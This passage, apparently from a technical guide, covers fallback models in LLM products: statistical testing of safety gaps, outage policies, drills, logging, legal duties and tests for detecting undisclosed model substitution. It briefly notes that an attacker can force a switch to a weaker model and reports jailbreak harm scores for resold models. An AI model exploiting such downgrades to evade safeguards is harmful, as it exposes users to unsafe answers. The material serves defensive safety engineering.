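A large gap takes relatively few prompts to detect. For failure rates of 0.2 and 4 percent, the formula gives about 220 prompts per model, but it is rough when so few failures are expected, so 300 or 400 would be safer. Telling 1 percent from 2 percent takes about 2,300 prompts per model. Small differences between rare failures may take too many prompts for most teams to measure.

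These numbers apply to each result the team wants to report separately. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 percent in each of three languages takes about 2,300 prompts per language. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With eight categories and three languages, the team makes 24 comparisons, and about one would look significant at the 5 percent level even if the models were identical. A surprising result in one group is a reason to test that group again with new prompts.

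### Paired comparison and the maximum acceptable gap

Sending the same prompts to both models allows a paired comparison, which can need fewer prompts. Some prompts are hard for any model, and pairing keeps them from distorting the difference. Here is one possible result for the homework app, with 2,000 disallowed prompts:

| | Fallback gives no harmful answer | Fallback gives a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
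| Primary gives no harmful answer | 1,919 | 77 |
| Primary gives a harmful answer | 1 | 3 |

The primary model fails on 4 prompts and the fallback on 80. Only the 78 prompts on which one model fails and the other passes provide evidence about which is worse. If the models were equally safe, each would account for about half of those failures, but the fallback accounts for 77 and the primary for 1. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven arising by chance.

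If *b* is the number of prompts on which only the fallback fails, and *c* the number on which only the primary fails, the gap between the failure rates is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. Its standard error is

√[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*] / *n*.

Here the gap is 76/2,000, or 3.8 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3.0 to 4.6 points.

Pairing helps more when the two models tend to fail on the same prompts. To distinguish a 1 percent failure rate from a 2 percent rate, a team needs about 800 prompts if the fallback fails on every prompt the primary fails on. It needs about 2,300 if their failures are unrelated, because pairing then doesn't reduce the number.

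A paired test can show that the fallback is worse, but failing to find a difference does not show that it is safe. Suppose the company tests only 300 prompts. The primary model fails on one, and the fallback fails on that one and three others. McNemar's test finds no significant difference (*p* = 0.25), yet the fallback failed four times as often. The confidence interval for the gap extends to about 2 percentage points, so the company can't rule out a gap nearly that large.

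A better approach is to set a maximum acceptable gap before running the test and pass the fallback only if the whole confidence interval is below that limit. A small test then tends to fail because its interval is wide, so a team can't get a pass by using too few prompts. When there are only a handful of failures, the team should use statistical software to calculate an exact interval, because the formula above can make the interval too narrow. With no failures, the formula gives an interval of zero width.

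The team should base the limit on how much harm it is willing to accept. Suppose students send the homework app 5,000 disallowed requests a day, or about 625 during a three-hour outage. Each percentage point of gap would add about six harmful answers per outage, so a maximum gap of 0.5 points would allow about three. The team must decide whether that is acceptable before it sees the results, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose a limit that the fallback already meets.

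The fallback also needs a limit on its own failure rate. If both models gave harmful answers to 19 percent of requests about eating disorders, the gap would be zero, but neither would be fit for a homework app. Abbas and colleagues recommend setting a maximum probability for each kind of severe failure and not exceeding it for any gain in speed or usefulness. The homework company could set a strict limit for self-harm and a looser one for violent stories. It also needs a maximum gap for over-refusal, because otherwise the fallback could meet every safety limit by refusing so many requests that it was useless.

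The team should repeat the test whenever a model, filter, system prompt or gateway changes. For example, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists two October 2026 updates that cover GPT-6 Luna, so the September results in the jailbreak table may not describe the current version.

### Why results must be split by serving model

Suppose the homework app has one three-hour outage in a 30-day month. Students send 5,000 disallowed requests a day at a steady rate, and the two models have the failure rates from the earlier example.

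| Serving model | Disallowed requests | Harmful answers | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 149,375 | about 299 | 0.2% |
| Fallback | 625 | about 25 | 4% |
| Whole month | 150,000 | about 324 | 0.22% |

During those three hours, students would receive about 25 harmful answers instead of about 1. The monthly total would rise only from 300 to about 324. A total of around 300 could easily vary by 17 or more from month to month by chance, so nobody would notice the increase unless the team split the results by serving model.

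Testing the live product without controlling which model answers has the same problem. If the company sent 2,000 disallowed test prompts to the app at random times during that month, only about eight would reach the fallback model. If that model failed on 4 percent of such prompts, all eight responses would probably be safe, and the company could conclude that its product was safe despite having learned almost nothing about the fallback.

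## Choosing what happens when the primary model fails

When its primary model fails, a product can switch to another model, show an error, hold the request until the primary model returns, or give a prewritten answer. These options differ in availability, safety and cost.

| What the product does | Availability | Safety | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows an error message | None | No harmful answers, but no help either | Almost nothing |
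| Queues the request | Answers arrive late | Same as the primary model | Low |
| Gives scripted answers | Common questions only | Known in advance, if someone keeps them up to date | Writing and upkeep |
| Uses the same model at another host | High, unless the model itself is withdrawn | Same trained refusals, but filters may differ | A second contract and perhaps reserved capacity |
| Uses a tested equivalent from another company | High, even if a whole provider fails | Measured and within the team's limits | A second set of prompts and repeated tests |
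| Uses a smaller model with fewer functions | Partial | Measured for the functions that remain | Tests, plus code to block the other functions |
| Uses a smaller model with all functions | High | Often unknown | Little to set up |

An error message is more useful if it gives the user another way to do the task. *The Model API Is Tier 0 Now*, an opinion piece on the engineering blog tianpan.co, recommends a plain notice that the assistant is unavailable, with a link to the manual route. A queue suits work that nobody is waiting for, such as summaries and reports. It also keeps those jobs from using up the backup model's capacity while people are waiting for live answers.

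Scripted answers include stored replies to common questions and the keyword search or rule-based system that the model replaced. Stored replies can go out of date, and a loose match can return the answer to a different question. If the pharmacy's software treated two similar medicines as a match, a customer could get the leaflet advice for the wrong one. The blogger suggests giving stored answers an expiry date and showing an error when the match is doubtful.

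Switching to the same model at another host changes the least, but it would not have helped when the government order made Fable 5 unavailable to everyone. A backup model from another company can also fail at the same time as the primary if both companies rely on the same supplier. According to tianpan.co, a fault at the network company Cloudflare in November 2025 took ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity offline for about three hours.

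Restricting a smaller model to fewer functions is safe only if something outside the model enforces the restriction. If the homework company's small model passed its tests on maths and grammar but not on open conversation, the app could remove the other functions from the screen and reject unrelated messages before they reach the model. An instruction in the system prompt would not be enough, because the small model might not follow it.

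Airbnb's customer support assistant uses software to limit what its smaller model can do. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a large model that chooses actions, such as opening a cancellation form, and a smaller one that writes the reply. If the large model takes too many steps or makes an invalid tool call, the smaller one writes a cautious reply from the information already available. The smaller model can't add an action, because the software blocks any that the large model did not select. In a comparison on about 1,000 conversation turns, 2.14 percent of the old system's responses referred to actions that didn't exist, while none of the new system's did. That result comes from ordinary operation, so it supports the software check but doesn't show how the assistant performs in an outage.

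### Amazon's argument against fallback

Amazon almost never uses fallback in its own services. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* defines fallback as using a different mechanism to get the same result, and failover as sending the request again to another copy of the same service. By these definitions, switching to the same model at another host is failover, and switching to a smaller model is fallback.

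According to AWS, the main problem with fallback code is that it rarely runs. A bug can remain in the code for months or years before anything triggers it, and by then the engineers who wrote the code may have forgotten how it works. Tests rarely reproduce the conditions of a real outage, in which many machines are overloaded at once. The fallback therefore gets its first serious use when other things are already going wrong, and it may add to the load. It is also usually worse than the primary in some way, since otherwise the service would use it all the time.

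Amazon's retail website had a failure of this kind around 2001. A new feature showed the shipping speed of each product. Each web server kept these speeds in a cache, a local store of recent results, to avoid querying the supply chain database for every page. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for several months, until all the caches failed at around the same time. Every web server then queried the database, which locked up and took the whole website down. Amazon's warehouses worldwide used the same database, so they stopped too. Without the fallback, customers would have lost only the shipping speeds.

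A fallback model could also fail under sudden load, for example if its quota covered only a tenth of normal traffic. But weaker refusals can be harder to notice than an overloaded database, because the model keeps answering.

Instead of keeping a backup, Amazon prefers to make the main system more reliable, return the error so that the calling software can try again, or send data in advance to where it will be needed. A company that rents its model can't make the main system more reliable, because it doesn't control the provider's servers. Returning the error helps only if the caller can wait, and in a chatbot the caller is a person who may not want to. These differences are a good reason to keep some kind of backup for a rented model, even if Amazon can manage without one.

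Amazon's other advice still applies. If a service really needs a second path, AWS recommends using it in production as often as possible so that faults appear early. Similarly, tianpan.co suggests always sending a small amount of traffic to the second provider.

When the fallback is a model, following this advice reduces safety. If the homework company sent 1 percent of its traffic to the small model, that model would receive about 1,500 disallowed requests a month. At a 4 percent failure rate, it would give 60 harmful answers a month, more than the 25 it gave during the three-hour outage in the earlier example. If the fallback model failed only 0.7 percent of the time, half a percentage point more than the large model, the same traffic would add only seven or eight harmful answers a month.

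Regular use in production therefore makes sense only for a fallback model that has already passed its safety test. A team unwilling to send its fallback model 1 percent of traffic on a normal day should also hesitate to send it all traffic during an outage. A team can also send the fallback model copies of real requests and discard its answers, much as Zhao and colleagues did when they compared their old and new systems. This puts no users at risk, but it does not test the code that switches models.

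In *Mitigating LLM Outages*, engineers at ZenBusiness, which helps people set up companies, describe using an untested fallback. Their "Big Red Button" is a setting that sends every request in the company's gateway to one chosen model. They first used it in a real outage on 29 September 2025, when Google's Gemini service failed. They initially suspected their own latest update, then checked Gemini's status page and sent everything to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The errors stopped, although responses became slower on average.

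ZenBusiness had written and evaluated some of those prompts for Gemini, and acknowledges that they probably behave differently with another model. It does not report measuring how the answers changed. Its engineers considered any answer better than none, which may be reasonable for help with business paperwork but is harder to defend for questions about medicines. One of the engineers had made the switch, so the team knew it had happened.

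### When someone can force the switch

Web encryption once had a fallback that attackers could trigger. Browsers and websites encrypt their connection with a protocol called TLS, which replaced SSL. When a connection failed, many browsers tried again with an older version, in case the website's software was out of date. Möller, Duong and Kotowicz (2014), in *This POODLE Bites*, pointed out that network faults and attackers could also make a connection fail. An attacker who controlled the network could block each attempt to connect with a newer version until the browser used SSL 3.0, which had a weakness that no workaround could fix. The attacker could then recover a user's login cookie, using an average of 256 requests per byte.

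The remedy was a signal that the browser adds when it retries with an older version. *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller and Langley, 2015) requires a server that supports a newer version to refuse the connection when it receives this signal. The server doesn't have to work out whether an attacker or a network fault caused the retry, because the downgrade is unnecessary in both cases. A later standard has made this one obsolete.

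Moeller and Langley allow browsers to leave out the signal if the older version still provides acceptable protection. For example, when a new version of TLS has just come out, falling back smoothly to the previous one may be better than no connection. But they strongly recommend the signal for any fallback to SSL 3.0.

Similarly, anyone who can trigger the fallback in a language model product can choose to get answers from its weaker model, so that model has to be safe enough for people who seek it out.

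### When no answer is also harmful

Failing closed prevents harmful answers, but it can leave someone without help. A student who tells the homework app that she wants to hurt herself may not look for help elsewhere if she gets only an error message.

Suppose 200 students in distress write to the app during an outage. The small model would give 8 of them a harmful answer and the other 192 a good one. An error message would leave all 200 without an answer. With these invented numbers, the small model is the better choice unless a harmful answer is more than 25 times as bad as no answer. A harmful answer could easily be that much worse for a student thinking about suicide, but a team can't assume that an error message is always safer.

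Scripted help is a good compromise. The app can show a fixed message with a crisis line and the school counsellor's number without using a model. If this message prevented half the harm of giving no answer, the small model would be the better choice only if a harmful answer was less than 12.5 times as bad as no answer. The message should also say that nobody has read what the student wrote, so that she doesn't wait for a reply.

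The app still needs a way to identify who should see the message. A classifier that recognises distress won't work if it runs at the provider that has failed. A keyword filter can run anywhere but will miss students who express distress indirectly. The simplest solution is to include the crisis line in the outage notice that everyone sees, since students who don't need it can ignore it.

A scripted message can't listen or ask questions. Someone who has talked to a companion chatbot every evening for a year may find it cold, and it is uncertain how many people would call the number it gives. The message is a minimum for when no tested model is available, and having one doesn't remove the need to find a second host.

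### What suits four kinds of product

A children's toy should stop open conversation and play recorded stories or songs. Young children can't read a notice or judge a bad answer, and a parent may not be in the room. Nothing the toy does is urgent enough to justify using an untested model. It can also play a recorded message telling the child to talk to a grown-up about anything upsetting. The manufacturer should be able to switch every toy to recordings remotely, even without an outage, because the harmful answers reported from the Kumma teddy bear came from its normal model.

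For a companion chatbot, the best backup is the same model at another host, and the second best is an outage notice with crisis contacts. A different model, even a well-tested equivalent, may have a different manner, which can upset people attached to the original, as happened when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. A company that switches to one should tell users before the new model replies. A smaller model with every feature left on is a particularly bad choice, because the conversations are long and personal and some users are in crisis.

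A coding tool can let the user decide what to do when the primary model fails. Programmers can often check an answer by running the code, and many have a preferred second model. The tool should tell the user which model is answering and limit what an untested model can do. For example, it could let the fallback model suggest changes but require approval before the model overwrites a file or runs a command. Long background tasks can wait until the primary model is available again.

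During an outage, a customer-service bot can use scripted answers for questions about opening hours and returns, use a small model to look up orders, and pass the rest to staff. Refunds and account changes can wait for the primary model or a person. A pharmacy should give customers with dosing questions a pharmacist's phone number, because a tool call from the fallback model might fail without anyone noticing.

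### Design rules

Content filters should run at a point that every request and answer must pass through, whichever model is in use. The filters will then automatically cover any backup a developer adds later.

The product should switch only between pairs of models that a team has approved for the function in use, because a fallback model that is safe for help with grammar may not be safe for advice about eating. ZenBusiness plans to replace its single button with pairs of models that have similar speed, performance and cost. Those criteria are useful, but teams should also consider how much the models in each pair differ in safety.

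Anthropic's server-side fallback, the safety-triggered switch in its API, works from a list like this. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* gives the permitted pairs as of October 2026:

| Model that declined the request | Permitted fallback models |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | None |

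A developer can name up to three of the permitted models or let Anthropic choose one. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, if the chosen model is unavailable and the refusal stands, the response suggests a model to try directly, but the API does not look for an unapproved one. The API also rejects a request in advance if it uses a feature that any of the named fallback models lacks.

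This feature does not cover outages of the requested model, but a team can copy its design for their own outage fallback. The system would use a fixed list of model pairs and return a refusal or notice when no approved model is available.

A blocked request should not go to another model unless the team has approved that model for the same kind of request. When Anthropic chooses the fallback model, it does so based on which classifier blocked the request. If Anthropic recommends no model for that category, the refusal stands. A gateway that treats every block as an error cannot make this distinction.

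The team also needs a rule for when a filter fails. In the earlier homework company example, the large model without a filter gave harmful answers to 2 percent of disallowed requests, while the small model with a filter did so for 4 percent. If only the filter has failed, switching to the small model would produce more harmful answers. The company might keep the large model running for low-risk functions for a few minutes, but it should immediately shut off the small model if that has no filter, because its rate of harmful answers is then 20 percent. A toy or companion chatbot should shut down when its filter fails, regardless of which model is running.

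Each model needs its own version of the prompt, tested with that model, because a prompt that works on one model can fail on another, as Kondratiuk's did. The gateway should store the adapted prompt with the approved pair, so that a switch changes the model and the prompt together. Anthropic's server-side fallback lets developers change settings such as the maximum answer length for each fallback model, but the listed settings don't include the system prompt. A team that needs a different prompt would have to write its own retry code.

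Finally, the product needs a rule for returning to the primary model. If it returns after one successful request, it may switch users back and forth between models while the provider recovers. It is better to wait for a period without errors and then switch new conversations first, because in existing ones the primary model would have to continue from text the fallback model wrote.

Safety-triggered fallbacks need a different rule for returning to the original model, because the blocked request is still in the conversation. Anthropic therefore keeps sending a conversation to the fallback model for about an hour after a switch, although it warns developers that the original model may be tried again at any time. An outage fallback should instead expire after about a day unless a named person renews it.

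These rules could produce the following policy for the homework app, assuming the small model has passed its safety tests for maths and grammar only. The times are examples.

| Event | What the homework app does |
|---|---|
| The large model times out or returns an error | Tries once more, then uses the same model at a second host |
| Both hosts fail | Uses the small model, with its own prompt, for maths and grammar; shows the outage notice for everything else |
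| The small model fails too | Shows the outage notice to everyone |
| A filter or provider blocks a request | Shows the refusal and sends the request to no other model |
| A filter fails while the large model is running | Allows only maths and grammar for 10 minutes, then shows the outage notice |
| A filter fails while the small model is running | Shows the outage notice at once |
| A conversation is too long for the large model | Asks the student to start a new conversation |
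| The app reaches its spending limit | Alerts the team and keeps the large model |
| A student seems to be in distress | Shows the crisis line and the counsellor's number, whichever model is running |
| The small model, its prompt or a filter changes | Removes the small model from the approved list until it passes the tests again |
| The large model recovers | Returns new conversations to it after 15 minutes without errors |
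| The fallback has lasted 24 hours | Shows the outage notice unless a named manager renews the fallback |

The outage notice always includes the crisis line. The policy has separate rows for long conversations and spending limits because a gateway may otherwise treat either one as an outage and switch models. Anthropic also advises developers to set fallback on each request, because a shared setting can stop matching what the software is doing. A global override like ZenBusiness's is quick to use, but someone has to remember to turn it off.

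### What the law requires

The EU AI Act mentions backup plans but does not require every system to have one. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and allows them to achieve this through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". A provider could therefore choose a backup model or a safe shutdown.

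A backup model would probably have to meet the article's other requirements too. High-risk systems must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. An accuracy figure for only the primary model would be wrong whenever the fallback model was answering. These duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which probably excludes most ordinary chatbots. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and on 2 August 2028 for others.

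American laws on companion chatbots are more specific. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars an operator from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The law makes no exception for outages. An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

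Oregon and Washington have similar rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027. According to *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026), both states prohibit operators from offering a companion chatbot without a self-harm protocol. The protocol provisions Gluck sets out contain no exception for outages, though the laws may contain one elsewhere.

Under all three laws, turning the chatbot off during an outage should satisfy this duty, since the chatbot wouldn't be talking to anyone. Switching to a fallback model that the protocol doesn't cover is riskier. In California, an operator might argue that it still "maintains" a protocol even if the protocol briefly fails. That argument would be weaker in Washington, where the operator must both maintain and implement one. Washington law also defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot available or controls access to it, so a company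 probably can't avoid the duty by blaming its model provider.

Scripted help fits these laws well. Washington explicitly allows "automated" referrals to crisis services, as Gluck notes. Oregon may require more than one message, because the protocol it requires must include further intervention if a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after the first referral. California and Oregon also require annual counts of crisis referrals, so an operator must include those it makes during an outage.

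Many products fall outside these laws. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws, although it names only eleven, and reports that all of them require a crisis protocol. Most of the laws exempt customer-service tools, so the pharmacy's assistant would probably not be covered. California also exempts some voice assistants, but only if they neither sustain a relationship with the user nor tend to provoke an emotional response, so a talking teddy bear that befriends a child would have difficulty qualifying.

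## Testing the switch and detecting it in use

The company needs to test whether the homework app follows its outage policy. In an outage drill, the team makes the primary model fail in a test copy of the app and checks what students would have received. Once the app is live, the team also needs records and alerts that show which model is answering.

### Causing a real failure

LiteLLM's proxy, the version of the gateway that runs as a separate server, used to accept flags that simulated a failure. Since version 1.85.0, it strips these flags from incoming requests, and LiteLLM tells users to trigger a real provider error outside production. If an old test script still sends a flag, the primary model answers normally. A script that checks only for a successful answer will then report that the fallback works, even though it never ran.

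A small stand-in server at the primary model's address can return an error that triggers the switch, such as a 503. A gateway may handle each kind of failure differently, so each trigger in the inventory needs its own test. A stand-in that accepts the request but never replies tests how the gateway handles a timeout, and one that returns error 429 tests how it handles a rate limit. For content blocks, LiteLLM recommends sending a request that the primary provider actually rejects. In the homework app, that test should end with a refusal and no call to another model.

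The test copy should have the same gateway version, prompts and filters as the live app, but its tools should connect to test accounts. Otherwise a test prompt about self-harm could alert a real counsellor.

### The drill, step by step

This version of the drill follows the homework app's policy, which allows the small model to answer only maths and grammar questions.

| Step | What the team does | Pass criterion |
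|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts test conversations with the large model, including some with refused requests | The records name the large model for every answer |
| 2 | Makes the first host fail | The same model answers from the second host |
| 3 | Makes the second host fail too | The small model answers maths and grammar questions; everything else gets the outage notice |
| 4 | Runs the safety prompts during and after the switch | Failure rates stay within the limits set beforehand, and no unapproved model answers |
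| 5 | Disables the filter while the small model is answering | The outage notice replaces all answers at once |
| 6 | Restores the filter, then makes the small model fail | The notice appears after a fixed number of attempts |
| 7 | Restores the large model | New conversations return to it after 15 minutes without errors |
| 8 | Continues the conversations that crossed the switch, in both directions | The history is complete, refused requests stay refused, and tool calls reach their destination |

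The drill should fail if the record is wrong or missing, even if every answer was safe, because the team would need that record to investigate a real incident. The team should confirm the serving model at step 3, before running hundreds of safety prompts, because otherwise it may test the wrong model.

The prompts in step 4 should start before the large model fails, so that some answers are still streaming when the switch happens. LiteLLM warns that a fallback may not be able to restart an answer once the app has received part of it. The student might see half an answer and an error, or an answer that two models wrote. In Anthropic's safety-triggered fallback, for example, the existing text stays on the screen and the fallback model continues from it, according to Bricken and colleagues. An output filter should therefore check the combined text.

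The filter needs a separate test because a model that refuses every prompt can hide a missing filter. The team can add a harmless nonsense phrase to the filter's block list and ask the model to repeat it. If the phrase reaches the screen, the filter did not run. The team should repeat the test with a filter that returns an error and with one that responds too slowly. The team may be unable to disable a filter that belongs to the provider, but it can have the stand-in server return a saved response containing the filter's error code and check whether the app reacts.

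### Whether the conversation survives

*ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) tests whether a fallback model still has access to what the user said before the switch. Each of its 150 synthetic conversations begins with a fact, such as the user's preference for Thai food, continues with unrelated chat, and ends with a question about the fact. The test then makes the primary model, GPT-4o mini, fail, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answers instead. Another model judges whether the answer contains the fact, and its judgments matched human labels on 19 of 20 trial examples.

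Claude recalled the fact in 744 of 750 switches (99.2 percent) when the gateway forwarded the whole conversation. It never did when the gateway forwarded only the last message, because the earlier messages were its only source for the fact.

Pandey and Singh call forwarding only the last message the industry standard, but they also write that LiteLLM forwards the identical request. That request normally contains the full history, so their result does not show that LiteLLM loses conversations. They work for Metriqual, which makes a gateway with history forwarding. The 750 switches came from running the same 150 conversations five times, so the result is less precise than it would be with 750 different conversations.

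Their accidental findings are more useful for a drill. With five conversations at once, history forwarding worked almost perfectly. With 100, an early version preserved the fact only about 28 percent of the time, because its shared store of histories mixed conversations together and Claude received pieces of other users' chats. Pandey and Singh fixed this bug in the test software, but any gateway that stores histories could have a similar one. In the homework app, it could put one student's message about self-harm into another student's conversation.

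The other fault appeared when 100 conversations fell back to a free Gemini service that allowed 15 requests a minute. Each failed request tried again after exactly two seconds, so the retries arrived together and kept using up the quota. Pandey and Singh solved this by making the wait before each retry longer and slightly random:

*t* = min(30, 2ᵃ + *u*) seconds,

where *a* is the number of earlier retries and *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. A drill with only a few test conversations would probably have missed both faults, so the team should run it with as many simultaneous conversations as a real outage would bring.

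ContinuityBench does not measure safety. It contains no disallowed requests, and a model that remembers a user's favourite cuisine may still fail to uphold an earlier refusal. It also doesn't test streaming or the return to the primary model. A team could adapt its design by replacing the fact the model must remember with one that affects safety. For example, a student could mention in her first message that she is recovering from an eating disorder, then ask for a low-calorie meal plan after the switch. A filter that reads only the latest message would probably let the request through, so a safe response would depend on whether the fallback model received the history and used it.

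### Recording which model answered

For every answer, the app should store the name of the model that served it, the model the app requested, the reason for any switch, the prompt version and the filter's result. Each gateway reports the serving model in a different place.

| Software | Where to find the serving model | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | The "model" field of the response | The requested model has to come from the app's own record |
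| Cloudflare | The "cf-aig-step" header | It contains a step number, not a model name |
| LiteLLM | The spending log and the "x-litellm-model-id" header | The log compares model groups; only the header identifies the deployment |
| Anthropic's server-side fallback | The "usage.iterations" list at the end of each turn | It covers safety-triggered fallback, not outages |

OpenRouter also charges for the model named in its response, so the team can use the bill to check which model answered. The team should convert Cloudflare's step number to a model name when it saves the answer. Otherwise, if someone later inserts another model into the list, an old record of "step 1" will point to the wrong model.

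With LiteLLM, the app should save both the log entry and the deployment named in the header. Log entries from before LiteLLM added fallback tracking don't include the number of fallbacks, so the team should treat that number as unknown, not zero.

In Anthropic's server-side fallback, later turns that go directly to the fallback model have no marker, so Bricken and colleagues recommend checking the usage list on every turn. The list has an entry for each attempt, and the type "fallback_message" identifies an attempt by a fallback model. The app should save the whole list because one answer can contain text from two models.

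### Alerts

*FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) divides gateway failures into loud ones, which cause errors or crashes, and silent ones, which return status 200 and pass every health check. Alerts based on error rates, response times and uptime miss the silent ones. Pandey and Singh list switching to a smaller model as an example of a silent failure, but they found no case documented well enough to include in their catalogue, which has only five entries.

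*Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (Yu, 2026) reports a silent failure in a translation system. The model received 30 paragraphs and returned one fluent paragraph, which the software accepted because it wasn't empty. The software also counted repeated retries as successes, and the saved translation had 600 paragraphs, compared with 629 in the source.

The homework company therefore needs alerts based on what is in its records. The thresholds below are examples.

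| Alert when | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| A model outside the approved list answers | A path missing from the inventory |
| An answer has no serving model on record | Broken logging, or a request that bypassed the gateway |
| The fallback model gives over 1 percent of answers for five minutes | An outage, a rate limit or a spending limit |
| The fallback has lasted 12 hours | A retired model, or an override that someone forgot |
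| A blocked request gets an answer from another model | A gateway that treats blocks as errors |
| A filter returns an error or no result | Unfiltered answers |
| One model's refusal rate changes sharply | A missing prompt, or an undisclosed change of model |
| The assistant promises a counsellor, but the alert server receives nothing | A tool call in the wrong format |
| Scheduled test prompts get more disallowed answers than usual | An undisclosed change of model |

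The first, fifth and sixth alerts should wake someone up, because students may already be receiving unsafe answers. An alert about a brief switch to an approved model can wait until morning if the app is following its policy.

The last alert is for model changes the provider does not disclose. Suppose the company sends 20 disallowed test prompts every hour and counts how many the model answers, before the output filter acts. In the earlier example, the large model answers 2 percent of such prompts and the small one 20 percent. An alert at three or more answers would catch the small model in about 79 percent of hourly batches and cause a false alarm about once every six days. The prompts should vary from hour to hour, because repeating the same 20 could give the same misleading result each time.

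### Detecting a switch from outside

People outside the company can usually judge which model they are using only from its answers. The Codex and Perplexity users were exceptions, because they found the model's name in logs or network traffic. Researchers have developed statistical tests for people without such evidence, mainly to catch companies that sell access to one model and secretly supply a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) includes unintentional substitution in its definition of the problem and lists a smaller model from the same family as one possible substitute. An outage fallback fits this definition if the seller still claims to be using the primary model.

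One approach, from *Model Equality Testing* (2024), compares two sets of answers to the same prompts. Set A comes from a trusted copy of the model and set B from the service under suspicion. If *s* is the average similarity between two answers, the test calculates

*D* = *s*(A, A) + *s*(B, B) − 2*s*(A, B).

If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should be as similar as answers from the same set, and *D* should be close to zero. The test can measure similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same character. *DiFR* (2025) describes a related test that ranks each answer from the service against about 100 answers from a local copy of the model. If the models match, the ranks should be spread evenly.

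Other methods look for a fingerprint, a pattern of answers that identifies a particular model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) asks questions that need only a one-token answer and compares how often each answer appears. It collected fingerprints of 165 models for less than $35. With about 120 questions, the rates of false alarms and missed mismatches were both 10.6 percent. The full set of questions reduced both to 7.3 percent.

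*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used both approaches to test three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Of 24 combinations of reseller and model, 11 failed the fingerprint check. For example, one reseller's GPT-4o mini looked more like the open model Qwen2.5-7B than the real GPT-4o mini. In a controlled test with known models, fingerprinting missed 5 percent of substitutions and comparing answer sets missed about 19 percent. Both raised false alarms less than 5 percent of the time.

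The resellers' answers were also more harmful than the official services' answers in some cases and less harmful in others, so detecting a different model doesn't show whether it is more dangerous. On a scale where higher means more harmful, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 under one jailbreak through Google's own service and about 0.67 through the resellers. Under another jailbreak, GPT-5 mini scored 0.02 through OpenAI and 0.04 through one reseller.

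These tests are harder when only some answers come from the substitute. The provider may also have changed a harmless setting, such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this situation. It runs a copy of the claimed model and measures how surprising that model finds each token of an answer. The answer's score is

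*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √Σ*σ*ₜ²,

where *s*ₜ is the surprise at token *t*, *H*ₜ is the surprise the model would expect on average, and *σ*ₜ² is its variance. A harmless change of settings tends to shift all the scores together, so the test first adjusts the temperature to cancel that shift. It then counts the answers that still score above 3, and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest provider would produce.

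With 200 requests, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on each of 26 services that appeared to be honest. When Mei and colleagues then took 10 percent of the answers from another model, the test detected the mixture at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings. The two older tests never detected a 10 percent mixture with short answers from the main substitute models, partly because Mei and colleagues had calibrated them to tolerate the same wide range of honest settings.

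The test detected a smaller model from the claimed model's family 83 percent of the time with short answers and 99 percent with long ones. It did much worse with the previous release of the claimed model. With long answers from one host, it detected that release at most 7 percent of the time, even with 400 requests and the older release answering a quarter of them. This weakness matters because products often fall back to an older release.

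API-TAIL also requires a copy of the claimed model, so it can't test Claude and GPT models that run only on their companies' servers. *KBF* (2026) avoids this requirement by comparing a reseller with the official service, at a cost of about $0.67 per audit for GPT-6 Astra. The official service may itself have failed during an outage, so the auditor would need to have collected its answers beforehand.

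None of these tests suits a consumer product perfectly, because the product's system prompt and filters also change the answers. One service in the API-TAIL study openly added its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79 to 99 percent of audits. It makes more sense to compare a product with its own earlier behaviour. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) records a baseline and later checks whether the model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tracks the probability the model gives each token, which costs about 1,000 times less than earlier methods. This second method works only if the service reveals those probabilities, which a chat window normally doesn't.

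Timing matters as much as the choice of test. Like the homework company's own test prompts, questions spread evenly over a month would almost all miss a three-hour outage. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a method for estimating the share of requests sent to another model, but averaged over the month that share would be tiny. It is better to collect baseline answers on a normal day and ask the same questions again while the provider's status page reports an outage. If the product has switched completely, every answer will come from the fallback model, which is much easier to detect than a mixture where only 10 percent do.

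If a test finds that the answers changed, the cause could be a server bug or a new system prompt rather than a different model. A test that finds no change covers only the period in which it was run. It is worth asking the company for its record of which model answered the requests before accusing it of switching models.

### What to tell users

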